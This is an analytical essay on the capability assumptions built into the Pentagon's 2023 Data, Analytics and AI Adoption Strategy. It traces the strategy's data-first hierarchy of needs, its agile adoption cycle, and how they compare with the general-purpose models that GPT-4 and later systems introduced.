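# Capability assumptions in the Pentagon's 2023 Data, Analytics and AI Adoption Strategy

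## What was the 2023 strategy, and how can its assumptions about AI be read?

The US Department of Defense released its Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy on 2 November 2023. The 26-page plan covers how the department should adopt these technologies, including how to manage its data, when to buy software and when to build it, whom to hire, and how to get tools into use. Its stated aim is "decision advantage", meaning that American commanders and managers make better and faster decisions than an adversary's. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the foreword and presented the plan to reporters at the Pentagon.

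Any plan for adopting AI depends on capability assumptions, meaning assumptions about what AI can do or will be able to do by the time people carry out the plan. These were unusually hard to get right in 2023. ChatGPT was released only in November 2022, and the heads of the companies behind the most capable models were talking openly about machines that might match people at most mental work within years.

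### The office behind the strategy

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), then less than two years old, wrote the strategy. Hicks ordered its creation on 8 December 2021, and it began work on 1 February 2022. In the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), a memo with the December order attached, she told the office to lead policy on data, analytics and AI, remove obstacles to their adoption, and build digital infrastructure that the rest of the Department could share.

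CDAO combined four existing organisations, according to its *Organization* page. One was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Department set up in 2018 to move AI into operational use, with early projects in predictive maintenance and disaster relief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The others were the Defense Digital Service, an in-house team of software specialists; the office of the Chief Data Officer; and Advana, an analytics programme developed under the Department's comptroller. A statute required the Chief Data Officer to report through the Chief Information Officer, so Hicks moved the Chief Data Officer's staff into CDAO but left that officer's own reporting line unchanged. Only the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center worked mainly on AI, which helps to explain why the strategy's title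 begins with data.

Craig Martell ran CDAO from June 2022 to April 2024. On 9 March 2023, he testified to the House of Representatives that he and his staff had first surveyed the Department's needs and then arrived at a "Digital Hierarchy of Needs" (Martell, 2023). This was an early form of the pyramid, with data at its base, around which CDAO later organised the strategy. The main design was therefore in place five days before OpenAI released GPT-4.

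Martell reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made Martell's former office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion", though defenders of the move argued that it would bring research and deployment closer together.

### What the document contains, and when CDAO wrote it

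The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced the AI Strategy of 2018 and the Data Strategy of 2020. (The Department dates the AI Strategy to 2018, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DoD Releases Additional Guidance on the Department's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2023), gives its publication date as 2019.) The AI Strategy called for central infrastructure for developing AI. The Data Strategy introduced seven goals for defence data, known as VAULTIS: visible, accessible, understandable, linked, trustworthy, interoperable and secure. CDAO kept those goals and combined data and AI in one plan.

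After a foreword and a short account of competition with China and others, CDAO defines decision advantage by five outcomes:

- awareness and understanding of the battlespace;
- adaptive planning and use of forces;
- fast, precise and resilient kill chains (a kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it);
- resilient supply and sustainment;
- efficient business operations.

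All five are things that armed forces were already trying to do. None is a level of machine ability.

The strategy sets six goals for the Department: improve its data management, deliver tools for business and warfighting, strengthen governance and remove policy barriers, invest in computing infrastructure that different parts of the Department can run separately but connect, build partnerships with industry, universities and allies, and hire and train people with digital skills. The implementation chapter gives CDAO the lead but leaves most of the work to the components (the military departments, combatant commands and agencies). Each component had 60 days to name the office responsible. CDAO was to review the strategy every year and later publish fuller guidance, including performance measures.

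The strategy's only appendix is about data quality. It repeats the VAULTIS goals and lists seven dimensions on which the owners of a data set should assess it, including accuracy, completeness and timeliness. Each dimension has sample questions, such as how often values fail to match reality. The strategy has no counterpart for models that would help a component judge what a given AI system can do.

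The Department's review office cleared the strategy for open publication on 27 June 2023. On 21 July, according to MeriTalk, CDAO's deputy head Margie Palmieri expected it to appear by the end of the summer, but it came out on 2 November. The published cover still bears the June date, which suggests that nobody revised the text in between. The strategy should therefore be compared with what was known about AI in June 2023, and what officials told reporters in November should be treated as separate evidence.

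The strategy's current status is less clear. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, issued a new AI strategy as a memo from the secretary. The memo's public text does not name or withdraw the 2023 strategy, but the secretary ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. Three months later the Department of the Air Force (2026) still cited the 2023 strategy, along with the new memo, as an authority for its AI plan.

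### Some terms

A task-specific model is an AI system built for one job. To make one that finds vehicles in aerial photographs, engineers collect many photographs in which people have marked every vehicle, then adjust the model's internal numbers until its markings agree with the human ones. The resulting model cannot summarise a report, and to find ships as well it needs training on photographs with the ships marked. Each new job requires new, suitable data and usually specialists who know how to use it.

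A general-purpose model reverses the order of work. Its developers train it once on a very large and varied body of material, and users then apply it to particular tasks, often just by typing an instruction. A single large language model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, can draft a letter, translate it and write a computer program. An organisation may still want to connect such a model to its own records, but it can get useful work from the model before putting those records in order.

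"Generative AI" partly overlaps in meaning with "general-purpose AI." "Generative" describes what a system produces (text, images, code), whereas "general-purpose" describes how many jobs it can do. In 2023 the two terms mostly described the same systems, and politicians were already distinguishing these from older ones. Opening a Senate hearing that September, Hickenlooper (2023), in *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, gave Alexa and Siri as examples of "Narrow-AI" and contrasted them with ChatGPT.

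Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a further step, in which AI matches people across most cognitive work. A timeline is a stated date, or span of years, by which someone expects a given capability. An AGI timeline means little without its author's definition of AGI, because a forecaster who counts only desk work will reach an earlier year than one who also requires physical skill. In 2023 the best-known timelines came from frontier labs, the companies training the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

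These terms help frame two questions about the strategy. Did CDAO see AI only as a tool for the Department's existing missions, or did it leave room for a general capability that might change those missions? And how do the strategy's assumptions about what AI would do, and how soon, compare with the timelines the labs gave in 2023?

### Reading assumptions from a text

CDAO did not write down a forecast, so most of what the strategy assumes about AI has to be inferred. In the Department of Defense's official announcement, *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023), Martell said that CDAO had chosen to describe how to strengthen the organisation rather than pick a handful of winning capabilities, since "what wins today might not win tomorrow".

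Military planners have a method for this kind of inference. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Army, defines an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" on which an organisation's plans or operations rest. An assumption is important if the plan would need significant changes if the assumption proved false. In a later book of the same title, Dewar calls such assumptions "load-bearing" and gives the example of a host who books a seafood restaurant without asking whether the guest eats seafood. The evening depends on that unstated assumption.

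Such beliefs are common. The RAND team examined a draft Army operating concept, talked to its drafters, and found 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated. Evidence for the 2023 strategy's assumptions likewise comes from explicit statements, premises built into its design, and omissions.

The strategy's explicit statements are the firmest evidence of its assumptions, because finding them takes no interpretation. The Department of Defense predicted that data, analytics and AI would spread through its systems until they were "nearly ubiquitous", and that demand for computing power would grow exponentially as adoption scaled. These predictions show only what the Department was willing to say in public, which may be more or less cautious than what its officials believed. Neither prediction has a date, and the strategy has no end year. This makes it hard to apply the test used by Dewar and colleagues,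 who judge whether an assumption is vulnerable by asking what could plausibly happen within a fixed planning period. Readers can still ask which of CDAO's assumptions have held up to December 2026, but they cannot fault CDAO for missing a deadline, since it set none.

Premises built into the design are harder to find. The test is whether the plan would have to change if the premise were false. For instance, CDAO generally allowed components with specialised needs to keep their own infrastructure, but said they should centralise certain AI development platforms because experts able to customise safe and reliable systems were scarce. This reasoning depends partly on the premise that putting AI to a new use requires an expert to customise it. If an ordinary officer could do so by typing instructions, experts would still be needed to test and secure the system, but their scarcity would hold back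 adoption much less, and this argument for centralising the platforms would weaken.

The test shows which assumptions the plan needs in order to make sense, but not whether anyone at CDAO consciously held them. Large organisations carry over assumptions when they reuse old documents, so a premise in a 2023 document may be a judgement from 2020 that nobody revisited. The appendix on data quality, for example, keeps a framework from 2020, partly so that components would not have to discard the plans they had built on it.

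A document's silence on a subject is the weakest evidence and the easiest to misuse. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, sets out three conditions for arguing from silence, which the philosopher John Lange gathered from handbooks of historical method. A surviving document must not mention the thing in question, its author must have meant to list everything of that kind, and the thing must be something the author could not have overlooked. Duncan argues that even when all three conditions are met, the silence can only make a conclusion probable.

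The reasoning can be put in terms of odds. Suppose one wants to know whether an author lacked some belief, and the author's text does not mention it. The silence multiplies the odds that the belief was absent by this ratio:

P(silence, if the belief was absent) ÷ P(silence, if the belief was present)

This invented example starts from even odds and assumes that an author without the belief would certainly have said nothing. If an author who held the belief would also have kept quiet nine times in ten, the ratio is about 1.1, and the probability that the belief was absent rises from 50 to 53 per cent. If an author who held it would have kept quiet only one time in four, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 80 per cent. Duncan objects that nobody has real figures for such calculations, but the example still shows that the strength of the inference depends on how likely the silence would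 have been had the author held the belief.

The term "AGI" appears nowhere in the strategy, but its absence is very weak evidence about whether the Department expected AGI. Lange's second condition is not met, because CDAO was not trying to list future capabilities, and Martell gave a reason for not doing so. An official who expected AGI by 2030 and another who thought the idea absurd could both have signed a paper about data standards, procurement and hiring, so the omission is about as likely either way.

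More telling, the strategy never mentions generative AI or language models. One passage does describe what had changed in the industry since the 2018 and 2020 strategies, listing new tools and services for "federated environments" (separately run systems that can share data), decentralised data management, and the development of analytics and AI. Hicks gave nearly the same list at the launch, but hers included generative AI. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon redefines its overarching plan to accelerate data and AI adoption* (2023) reports her saying that the strategy included updates to account for recent advances in federated environments, decentralised data management, "generative AI and more". CDAO could not have overlooked generative AI, because ChatGPT had been public for seven months when the text was cleared.

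Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the omission. CDAO's staff may have thought that the word "AI" covered the new systems, or they may have avoided naming any technology that could date the document. But this passage was the natural place to say that general-purpose models changed what the Department needed to do first, so the staff probably did not yet believe that in June 2023.

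## What does the hierarchy of needs assume about how AI is built?

According to the strategy, the Department first needed to improve its data. CDAO drew the reasoning as a pyramid, the "AI Hierarchy of Needs", with data at the base and AI at the top. The name refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of human needs, in which people look for food and shelter before self-fulfilment. The pyramid implies that the upper layers depend on the lower ones, so an organisation that wants AI has to start with its data. Whether that is true depends on how people build AI, which was changing in 2023.

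### Where the pyramid came from

The idea came from industry. Monica Rogati, who advised companies on data science, set it out in 2017 in HackerNoon's *The AI Hierarchy of Needs*. She found that companies kept asking her for AI before they had the means to use it. Her bottom layer was collecting data, such as what a company's customers do and what its sensors measure. The next layers were moving and storing the data reliably, then exploring and cleaning it, then analytics, which included deciding what to predict and preparing labelled examples. Simple algorithms and experiments followed, and then advanced machine learning.

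Rogati qualified her advice, which was for the technology of 2017, in two ways. First, she warned against using the pyramid as an excuse to spend a year building infrastructure that nobody used. At Jawbone, a maker of fitness trackers, the team built all the layers for sleep data first, and later did the same for steps and food. Second, she thought people were unwise to feed ready-made AI tools dirty data full of gaps and hope for the best, but she allowed that such tools might be able to handle it before long.

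By 2021 the pyramid was familiar to data scientists. In an interview with the software company RStudio (2021), Julia Silge described Rogati's version from memory, with machine learning "way at the top", and argued that most of the value in data science lay outside machine learning.

Martell had led machine learning teams at large technology companies before he joined CDAO. In late 2022, he argued in Nextgov's *DOD's new data king is skeptical of AI 'pixie dust'* that the Department should start with data. If it had clean, accessible and regularly updated data, he said, it would be "open to innovations as they come along". He wanted components to understand their own data well enough to build models themselves, rather than have CDAO hand out lots of new ones.

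Martell presented a "Digital Hierarchy of Needs" to Congress in March 2023, in CDAO's *Statement for the Record* (2023). It had four parts: data quality, advanced analytics, AI and machine learning services, and "key enablers" such as skilled staff and faster procurement. For the strategy, CDAO renamed it the AI Hierarchy of Needs, Rogati's title, and replaced AI services at the top with "Responsible AI". CDAO did not credit Rogati in either document, so the link to her is inferred from the hierarchy's name and shape and from Martell's background.

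### The layers and what supports them

The strategy's middle layer, above quality data, is "insightful analytics and metrics", meaning the models and charts that leaders need to see how their area is doing and why. CDAO called these "foundational models", which is confusing because AI researchers were already using "foundation model" for large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4. In the strategy, the phrase refers to more ordinary models, such as a statistical model behind a chart of spare-part shortages.

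Martell testified in March that military commanders had asked CDAO for analytics and dashboards more often than anything else, which explains why this layer has so much space in the plan. He said many existing tools ran on figures a month or a quarter old, and senior officials made decisions from PowerPoint slides. Demand for the middle of the pyramid therefore already existed and did not depend on developments in AI.

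Responsible AI, at the top of the pyramid, is the Department's approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with its ethical principles. It applies to every AI system alike. The pyramid doesn't indicate that some kinds of AI might need more from the lower layers than others.

Data governance, meaning rules about who owns a data set, who may see it and who corrects it, supports the base and middle of the pyramid. Testing, evaluation, validation and verification support the top by establishing whether a system works, meets its specification and suits its intended use. The enablers, such as hiring and training, surround the pyramid.

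CDAO let work on one layer begin before the previous one was finished. A user who asked for an advanced decision-support model could get a simple dashboard first and use it to refine their questions, and the data would improve as people used it. The Department of Defense was stricter about buying AI, and invited only customers "with clean, high-quality data" to look for commercial analytics and AI. The history on CDAO's current *Organization* page also supports a strict reading of the hierarchy, which it describes as "prioritizing precursors necessary for sustainable AI at scale".

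### What counted as good data

The strategy's appendix contains two checklists. One lists seven dimensions of data quality, which the table below illustrates with invented faults in a database of truck repairs.

| Dimension | What the data's owner checks | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values match reality | The database gives 12,000 miles; the odometer reads 120,000 |
| Completeness | The expected information is there | A third of the entries do not name the replaced part |
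| Conformity | The data follow agreed formats and standards | Some dates put the day first, others the month |
| Consistency | A value is the same wherever it occurs | A truck is "in service" here and "scrapped" in another database |
| Uniqueness | Each event has one record | One repair appears twice |
| Integrity | The data's origin and handling are on record | Nobody can tell who altered a repair date |
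| Timeliness | The data arrive soon enough to use | Repairs take six weeks to reach the database |

The other checklist, VAULTIS, is mostly about whether people can find and use the data. Data should be visible (users can locate it), accessible (they can retrieve it), understandable (a description explains it), linked (they can connect it with related data), trustworthy (they can rely on it for decisions), interoperable (systems can exchange it without changing its meaning) and secure (it is protected from misuse and tampering). CDAO thought the two lists depended on each other. Accurate repair records are of little use to a planner who can't find them, and a planner who can easily get false records may be worse off than one who has none.

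Neither list sets a minimum standard. The owner of each data set decides how much error is tolerable for its purpose, which is sensible because payroll records and weather logs need different levels of accuracy. But it also means that nobody could tell from the strategy when the base of the pyramid was good enough to build on.

The seven dimensions also suit tables better than prose, which is what language models mainly work on. CDAO defined completeness at the level of "the data set, row, or column" and uniqueness as one record for each event. A person checking a contract or an intelligence report, which is mostly prose, would ask different things, such as whether it is the latest version and whether a later document overrides it.

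### The technical premise

CDAO put data at the base of the pyramid because "all analytic and AI capabilities require trusted, high-quality data to support decision makers". This could mean only that anybody who relies on AI for a decision needs the information in its output to be right, which few people would dispute. It could also mean that an organisation has to put its own data in order before it can build or use AI. The order of the pyramid depends on the second claim, since the first would allow the Department to adopt AI and repair its records at the same time.

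The best evidence that CDAO held something like the demanding view is Martell's testimony to a House subcommittee on 14 September 2023. Under the heading "Use-Case Driven AI" in *How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, Martell (2023) described AI as a collection of separate applications. The civilian examples were talking to a phone, suggesting purchases, matching a passenger with a driver and ranking search results. The military ones included computer vision, language processing for navigating policy documents, and predictive maintenance. Martell said each case had different algorithms, measures of success and training data.

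If AI works that way, a department with a thousand uses for it needs suitable training data for each one, and only the department holds much of that data. It also needs people who can turn the data into models. Cleaning up the data is then the largest and slowest part of the job, so it makes sense to begin there, at the base of the pyramid.

Martell accurately described most of the AI that large organisations were using by 2023. His point about measures of success also holds for any AI system, because a translation and a maintenance forecast have to be judged by different measures. But his points about algorithms and training data were no longer generally true. GPT-4 had been out for six months, and one model with one set of internal numbers could do many of the language tasks for which engineers had once built separate systems.

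### A vehicle detector and a contract summary

Two tasks show where the premise holds: detecting and tracking vehicles to protect forces, and automatically searching policy and contract documents. Both are close to uses in which CDAO said in March 2023 that it had "seen great value."

Building, running and testing a model each require different data. Engineers build the model from training data, and users supply other data, such as a photograph or a document, when they run it. Testers need a third set, with correct answers attached, to measure how well the model performs. They must keep this set out of the training data, or the model may score well by having memorised the answers.

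Suppose an air base wants a vehicle detector. The team first decides what counts as a vehicle, and whether the detector needs to tell a truck from a tank. People then draw boxes around the vehicles in a set of photographs, which has to cover the conditions in which the model will be used, including snow, shadow, camouflage and different camera angles. The engineers usually start from a model that has already learned general features of images, so they need fewer labelled photographs, but they still need some. They train the model on most of these photographs and test it on the rest.

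Two measures summarise the test:

precision = correct detections ÷ all detections

recall = correct detections ÷ all vehicles present

If the test photographs contain 1,000 vehicles and the model marks 900 places, 810 of them correctly, its precision is 90 per cent and its recall is 81 per cent, with 90 false alarms and 190 missed vehicles. The base has to decide whether that is good enough. If it later buys a different camera, the team may have to collect and label photographs again.

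Suppose a contracting office wants summaries of its contracts. With a general-purpose model, an employee supplies a contract and asks for the price, the delivery dates and the grounds for termination. The office doesn't have to train a model, but it needs the right document in a form the model can read, and permission to share it with whoever runs the model. It should also test the results. Lawyers could list ten important facts in each of 50 contracts and count how many of the 500 the model omits or gets wrong. That is perhaps a week or two of work, compared with months for the detector.

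| | Vehicle detector | Contract summary by a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data from the Department | Many labelled photographs, covering the expected conditions | None |
| Data supplied at use | The new photograph | The current contract and all its amendments |
| Data for testing | Separate labelled photographs | Contracts whose important facts lawyers have listed |

Bad data causes errors in both columns, but at different points. If the people labelling photographs mistake tractors for trucks, the detector learns the mistake and repeats it wherever it is used. If the contract file lacks an amendment that moved delivery from March to June, the model may summarise the file perfectly and still give the wrong month. The office can correct this by finding the amendment, without first cleaning the whole archive, but it needs some way of knowing that the amendment exists.

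CDAO's plans suited the detector better. Martell's testimony describes "scaffolding", shared services for anyone developing AI for the Department, including labelling data, storing prepared inputs for models and cataloguing models. The contracting office has little use for the first two, but it needs the testing service as much as the air base does, and arguably more, because an error in fluent prose is easier to miss than a box mistakenly drawn around a tree.

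### What GPT-4 had shown by June 2023

CDAO could have learned that general-purpose models might work this way from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which appeared in March, more than three months before the Department cleared the strategy for publication.

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a range of exams written for people, without training it specifically for them. Some questions were in the training data anyway, so OpenAI also ran each exam without those questions and reported the lower of the two scores. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of test takers. GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. GPT-4 also earned the top grade in Advanced Placement biology and art history, which are university-level exams for school pupils.

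GPT-4's results were uneven. It scored 2 out of 5 in Advanced Placement English literature, solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems and ranked in the bottom 5 per cent on a competitive programming site.

AI had progressed quickly in law. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* found that GPT-3.5 did not yet pass the exam's multiple-choice part, though it scored well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

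Another set of results in OpenAI's report attracted less attention but is more relevant to the premise. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with the best previous systems on seven standard tests, including systems tuned for a particular test. GPT-4 received at most a few worked examples in its instructions.

GPT-4 was given at most 25 worked examples per test, and none on the programming test, yet it beat the tuned systems on six of the seven tests. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, it scored 86.4 per cent against 75.2 for the best tuned system. It lost on a test of reading comprehension and arithmetic, by 80.9 to 88.4. Its win on a school mathematics test is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had put part of that test's practice material into GPT-4's training data.

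The bar exam figure became the most famous result and has held up least well. A percentile depends on the comparison group, and Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that OpenAI had not documented how it reached the 90th percentile. The figure roughly matched a chart for the February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates were retaking the exam after failing it. The same score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates and about the 62nd among people sitting the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, it was at the 48th percentile according to the paper's abstract, or the 45th according to its table, and at about the 15th on the essays alone. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the grading of the essays.

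Martínez posted the paper in May 2023, nearly six weeks before the Department cleared the strategy, so a careful reader at CDAO had reason to discount the headline result. But the correction does little to support the premise. A model with no special training for the bar exam still did about as well on it as an average new lawyer, and the same model could answer biology questions and write computer code.

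In June 2023 the premise was already doubtful for the contracts, even though exam results are a poor guide to performance at work and OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors. OpenAI's report contains no trial on defence contracts, but a contracting office could have run one in an afternoon on any documents it was free to show to an outside company. The premise was sound for the vehicle detector. GPT-4 accepted images, but OpenAI had only preliminary results on a narrow set of vision tests, and nothing in them suggested that it could identify trucks in aerial images.

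As of late 2026, general-purpose models do far more than answer the kind of exam questions GPT-4 was scored on. They also work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks using other software. By the Department's own count, its staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of these agents by June 2026.

### A purpose-built tool gives way

The Department has since run something close to the contract example. Tens of thousands of documents govern how it operates, and they sit in different repositories and change at different times. To search them, two of the organisations that later became part of CDAO built a tool called GAMECHANGER, according to CDAO's account of the project. *Super Intelligence Simplifies DOD Decision Making*, a page by the contractor Booz Allen, describes how engineers took language models that others had already trained on large bodies of text and trained them further, or fine-tuned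 them, on the Department's policy language. By 2024 the tool drew on more than 40 authoritative sources, according to a fact sheet from the Department of Defense (2024).

On 23 June 2026, CDAO (2026) announced that policy search would move to GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Department staff access to commercial general-purpose models. In a later version of the announcement, CDAO said it was connecting GAMECHANGER's data to the platform's models, beginning with Google's Gemini Enterprise, and retiring the old application. The change replaced GAMECHANGER's specially trained model but kept its library of more than 50,000 documents.

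This is consistent with the idea that general-purpose models need an organisation's records but don't need the organisation to train them. However, it is a single case, and CDAO gave convenience as the reason, because the new location was open to all employees. CDAO published no comparison of how accurately the old and new tools answer policy questions.

### The best defence of starting with data

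GAMECHANGER's library also points to the strongest argument in CDAO's favour. A general-purpose model learns from public and licensed material, so it cannot have learned how many working trucks a brigade in Poland has this morning. To answer that, it needs access to accurate records from the brigade. If two databases disagree about a truck, a better model may notice the conflict, but it cannot inspect the truck to find out which is right.

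Bad records may do more damage with a language model than with older software. A dashboard tends to show a missing value as a blank, while a language model may write a confident sentence that hides the gap. The risk grows when AI agents act on what they read, for example by ordering parts.

So Martell was probably right that a sound data foundation would leave the Department open to later innovations. Catalogues, access rules and accurate stock records are useful with almost any AI. But the argument is weaker as a defence of the pyramid's order. It shows that the Department needs good records for questions that depend on them, but many tasks, such as drafting a letter or explaining code, depend on few internal records or none. It also means the records are needed when AI is used rather than when it is trained, so an office can start with the records that one task requires. Rogati had told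 companies to build the pyramid this way.

### The state of defence data since 2023

If the Department had spent three years repairing the base of the pyramid, the results should show in Advana, its main data platform. Advana began in 2019 as a way to reconcile incompatible databases for a financial audit (Breaking Defense, 2026). Other officials found it useful and started using it too. In March 2023 CDAO reported that Advana held almost two petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) from more than 390 sources. By May 2025 it held 65.7 petabytes from 437 systems, according to the Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026).

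The audit, dated 7 May 2026, covers the connections through which 387 non-financial systems send data to Advana. CDAO had no agreement with the owners of 78 of these systems about who was responsible for what. It had not set up general checks that incoming values were valid, such as having the right length or format, and left users to request checks or build their own. When a transfer failed, Advana generated an error message but did not automatically send it to the source system's owner. Of the 29 people with special privileges over the connections, 26 had access forms that did not support those privileges.

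The strategy's own appendix covers this kind of failure. Its first sample question under accuracy is how often values fail to match their assigned format. The failures are also hard to reconcile with Martell's September 2023 testimony that the Department was creating processes to check data for errors and inconsistencies before and after using it in models. CDAO told the auditors that it was short of staff and had not thought the federal security standard behind these controls applied to every system. Ten of the auditors' twelve recommendations remained unresolved when their report was published.

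The Department of War Inspector General's audit showed that CDAO had little assurance about the data in Advana, but it did not test whether the data were accurate. Users of all three systems that the auditors examined closely had written their own checks. Senior leaders' staff could name only a few cases in which those leaders routinely used the non-financial data.

It also doesn't show that CDAO's emphasis on data was mistaken. Part of the trouble was that the Department stopped paying for the data work. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) quotes a person who said that contract staff had been cut by 80 per cent and that turnover was close to 60 per cent. Current and former officials told the outlet that the losses were crippling Advana.

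The passage on data in the secretary's January 2026 AI strategy emphasizes access. The Department of War gave components 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data and the ways to access it, which a May 2021 memo had already required. CDAO may order the release of any of the Department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, subject to security rules. A component that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. In VAULTIS terms, the passage aims to make data visible and accessible, but it sets no standard for accuracy.

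A second memo of the same day, the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), calls for quality assurance of financial, acquisition, logistics and readiness data, chiefly so that the Department can pass its audit in 2028. In the memo, the deputy secretary also split Advana into three programmes, one of which, the War Data Platform, is to give AI agents and other applications a standard way to reach data. In May 2026, Andrew Mapes of CDAO still described the priority as "modernizing the data layer" in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

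The new leadership thus kept the view that AI needs the Department's data but dropped the idea that the data must come first. In the January strategy, the secretary told CDAO to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. No office could collect, clean and label training data for its own use of a model in that time, so the deadline makes sense only if most uses do not require such data.

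In one area, its financial audit, the Department even plans to use AI to cope with unreliable data. Its earlier plan for passing the 2028 audit relied on internal controls, the routine checks that catch errors as records come in. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reviewed the revised plan and found that staff will test large samples by hand and use AI tools where needed to confirm that the balances are right. GAO called the renewed attention to the audit encouraging but still had questions about the approach. AI would help repair the base of the pyramid, roughly as Rogati had thought tools might one day do.

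AI adoption went ahead without the repairs. Less than seven weeks after the inspector general's report, CDAO counted more than 1.6 million people who had used GenAI.mil in its first six months. That is hard to reconcile with the demanding reading of the premise, on which an organisation with data in this state should have struggled to use AI at all. The count does not measure the quality of the resulting work. CDAO says that many tasks that used to take months now take days, but its announcement includes no measurements, and the auditors' doubts about the data still apply to any task that draws on Advana.

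## How much change could the agile adoption model absorb?

The strategy includes a pyramid that ranks what the Department needs and a cycle that describes how it should adopt AI. The Department should give people an early version of a tool, learn from how they use it, improve it and repeat. CDAO called this the agile approach to adoption, after a school of software development in which developers release small changes often instead of designing a whole system in advance.

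Martell connected the two on launch day by telling reporters that the pyramid's order was logical rather than temporal and that work on all its layers would proceed at the same time, according to McKay in *U.S. Department of Defense Releases New AI Strategy to Accelerate AI Adoption*. This is looser than the strict reading of the hierarchy, but Martell gave this explanation in November, and the text cleared in June doesn't include it.

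The cycle also took the place of a forecast. An organisation that can adjust quickly has less need to predict what AI will do, provided it adjusts faster than AI changes.

### The cycle, step by step

A team starts with a user's problem and builds a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that somebody can use for real work. The team tries it where the users are, whether at a headquarters with fast networks or in a field unit with hardly any bandwidth. Users, developers, testers and subject specialists then report what went wrong, and the developers revise the product. A capability that passes rigorous testing gets continuing support and a route to wide use. The Department of Defense expected this process to cut deployment times to "hours or days, not months or years".

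Two projects in CDAO's March 2024 testimony to Congress show the cycle in practice. In 2023, CDAO ran four Global Information Dominance Experiments, in which military commands tried prototype and commercial software on live data and working networks. At the last one, the Department declared a "minimum viable capability" for the Joint Staff and combatant commands to coordinate across regions.

The other project, Smart Sensor, puts AI aboard the MQ-9 Reaper drone so that the aircraft can identify objects itself instead of sending all its video over a low-bandwidth data link. The system had been built for use over land, and in fiscal year 2023 the team took it to the Indo-Pacific, partly to retrain it quickly for use over the sea. CDAO reported useful lessons and some unmet objectives. Getting the software into service was much slower than retraining and testing it. The Marine Corps planned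 to begin operational use in the last three months of 2025, at least two years after that deployment.

CDAO stated the idea behind the cycle most plainly when it discussed risk. It wrote that wider use of AI would bring technical vulnerabilities, which the Department would manage "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment powered by campaigns of learning". The forecasting here refers to vulnerabilities, but CDAO applied the same reasoning to planning in general. In the implementation chapter, it wrote that the "nonlinear evolution" of these technologies gave strategists "unique foresight challenges, especially for resource planning", and again prescribed staying adaptive. CDAO's staff therefore knew that progress might not be steady, and they chose not to estimate it.

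The strategy also says that each release would reduce risk a little. That is reasonable when each release improves the same product, but less so when a supplier replaces the underlying model. The new model may fix old faults and introduce new ones, and testers then have to repeat much of their work. Klare (2023) complains in *Pentagon Struggles to Exploit Advances in AI* that the strategy claims to balance speed and safety but overwhelmingly emphasizes speed. CDAO would answer that testers are part of the loop, but it gave no instruction for what to do when a new version arrives before they have finished testing the last one.

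Martell reasoned the same way when he said he named no winning capabilities because today's winners might lose tomorrow. By March 2024 he was making a stronger claim, telling Congress that the strategy would help the Department adapt to new technologies "as they come along" and positioned it to adopt "whatever new data- and AI-enabled technology has disrupted the industry". This claim makes two assumptions about AI, though it sounds as if it makes none. It assumes that new technology will reach the Department in a form it can adopt, and that the Department can safely wait until the technology has disrupted industry.

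Large language models were the obvious test of this approach, and Martell said in the same testimony that they had required "a good deal of agility". Hicks had set up a separate task force in response to them three months before the strategy came out.

### Who chooses, who buys and who builds

CDAO left most decisions to the components because their missions and the state of their data differed so much. The strategy made an exception for AI development platforms, some of which components were to centralise because experts were scarce. By launch day Martell had moved further towards decentralisation. Commercial vendors now sold complete pipelines of tools for preparing data, training and deploying a model, and monitoring its performance, and McKay reports that Martell thought this made a central pipeline built by the Department redundant. In remarks that Klare quotes, he said components could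 use whichever pipeline they needed, provided they kept to certain "patterns of behavior", such as monitoring models over time, labelling training data properly and publishing results for the rest of the Department.

The exception was still in place in 2024, when CDAO was paying for Alpha-I, a portfolio of shared development tools that included a common data-labelling service. But the Department gave up its older shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation. According to the status updates in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), officials had merged the platform's main parts into Advana by January 2023, and CDAO confirmed in September 2025 that the Department had stopped supporting the platform and had developed alternatives. This is some evidence that the Department could drop its own infrastructure when something better was available.

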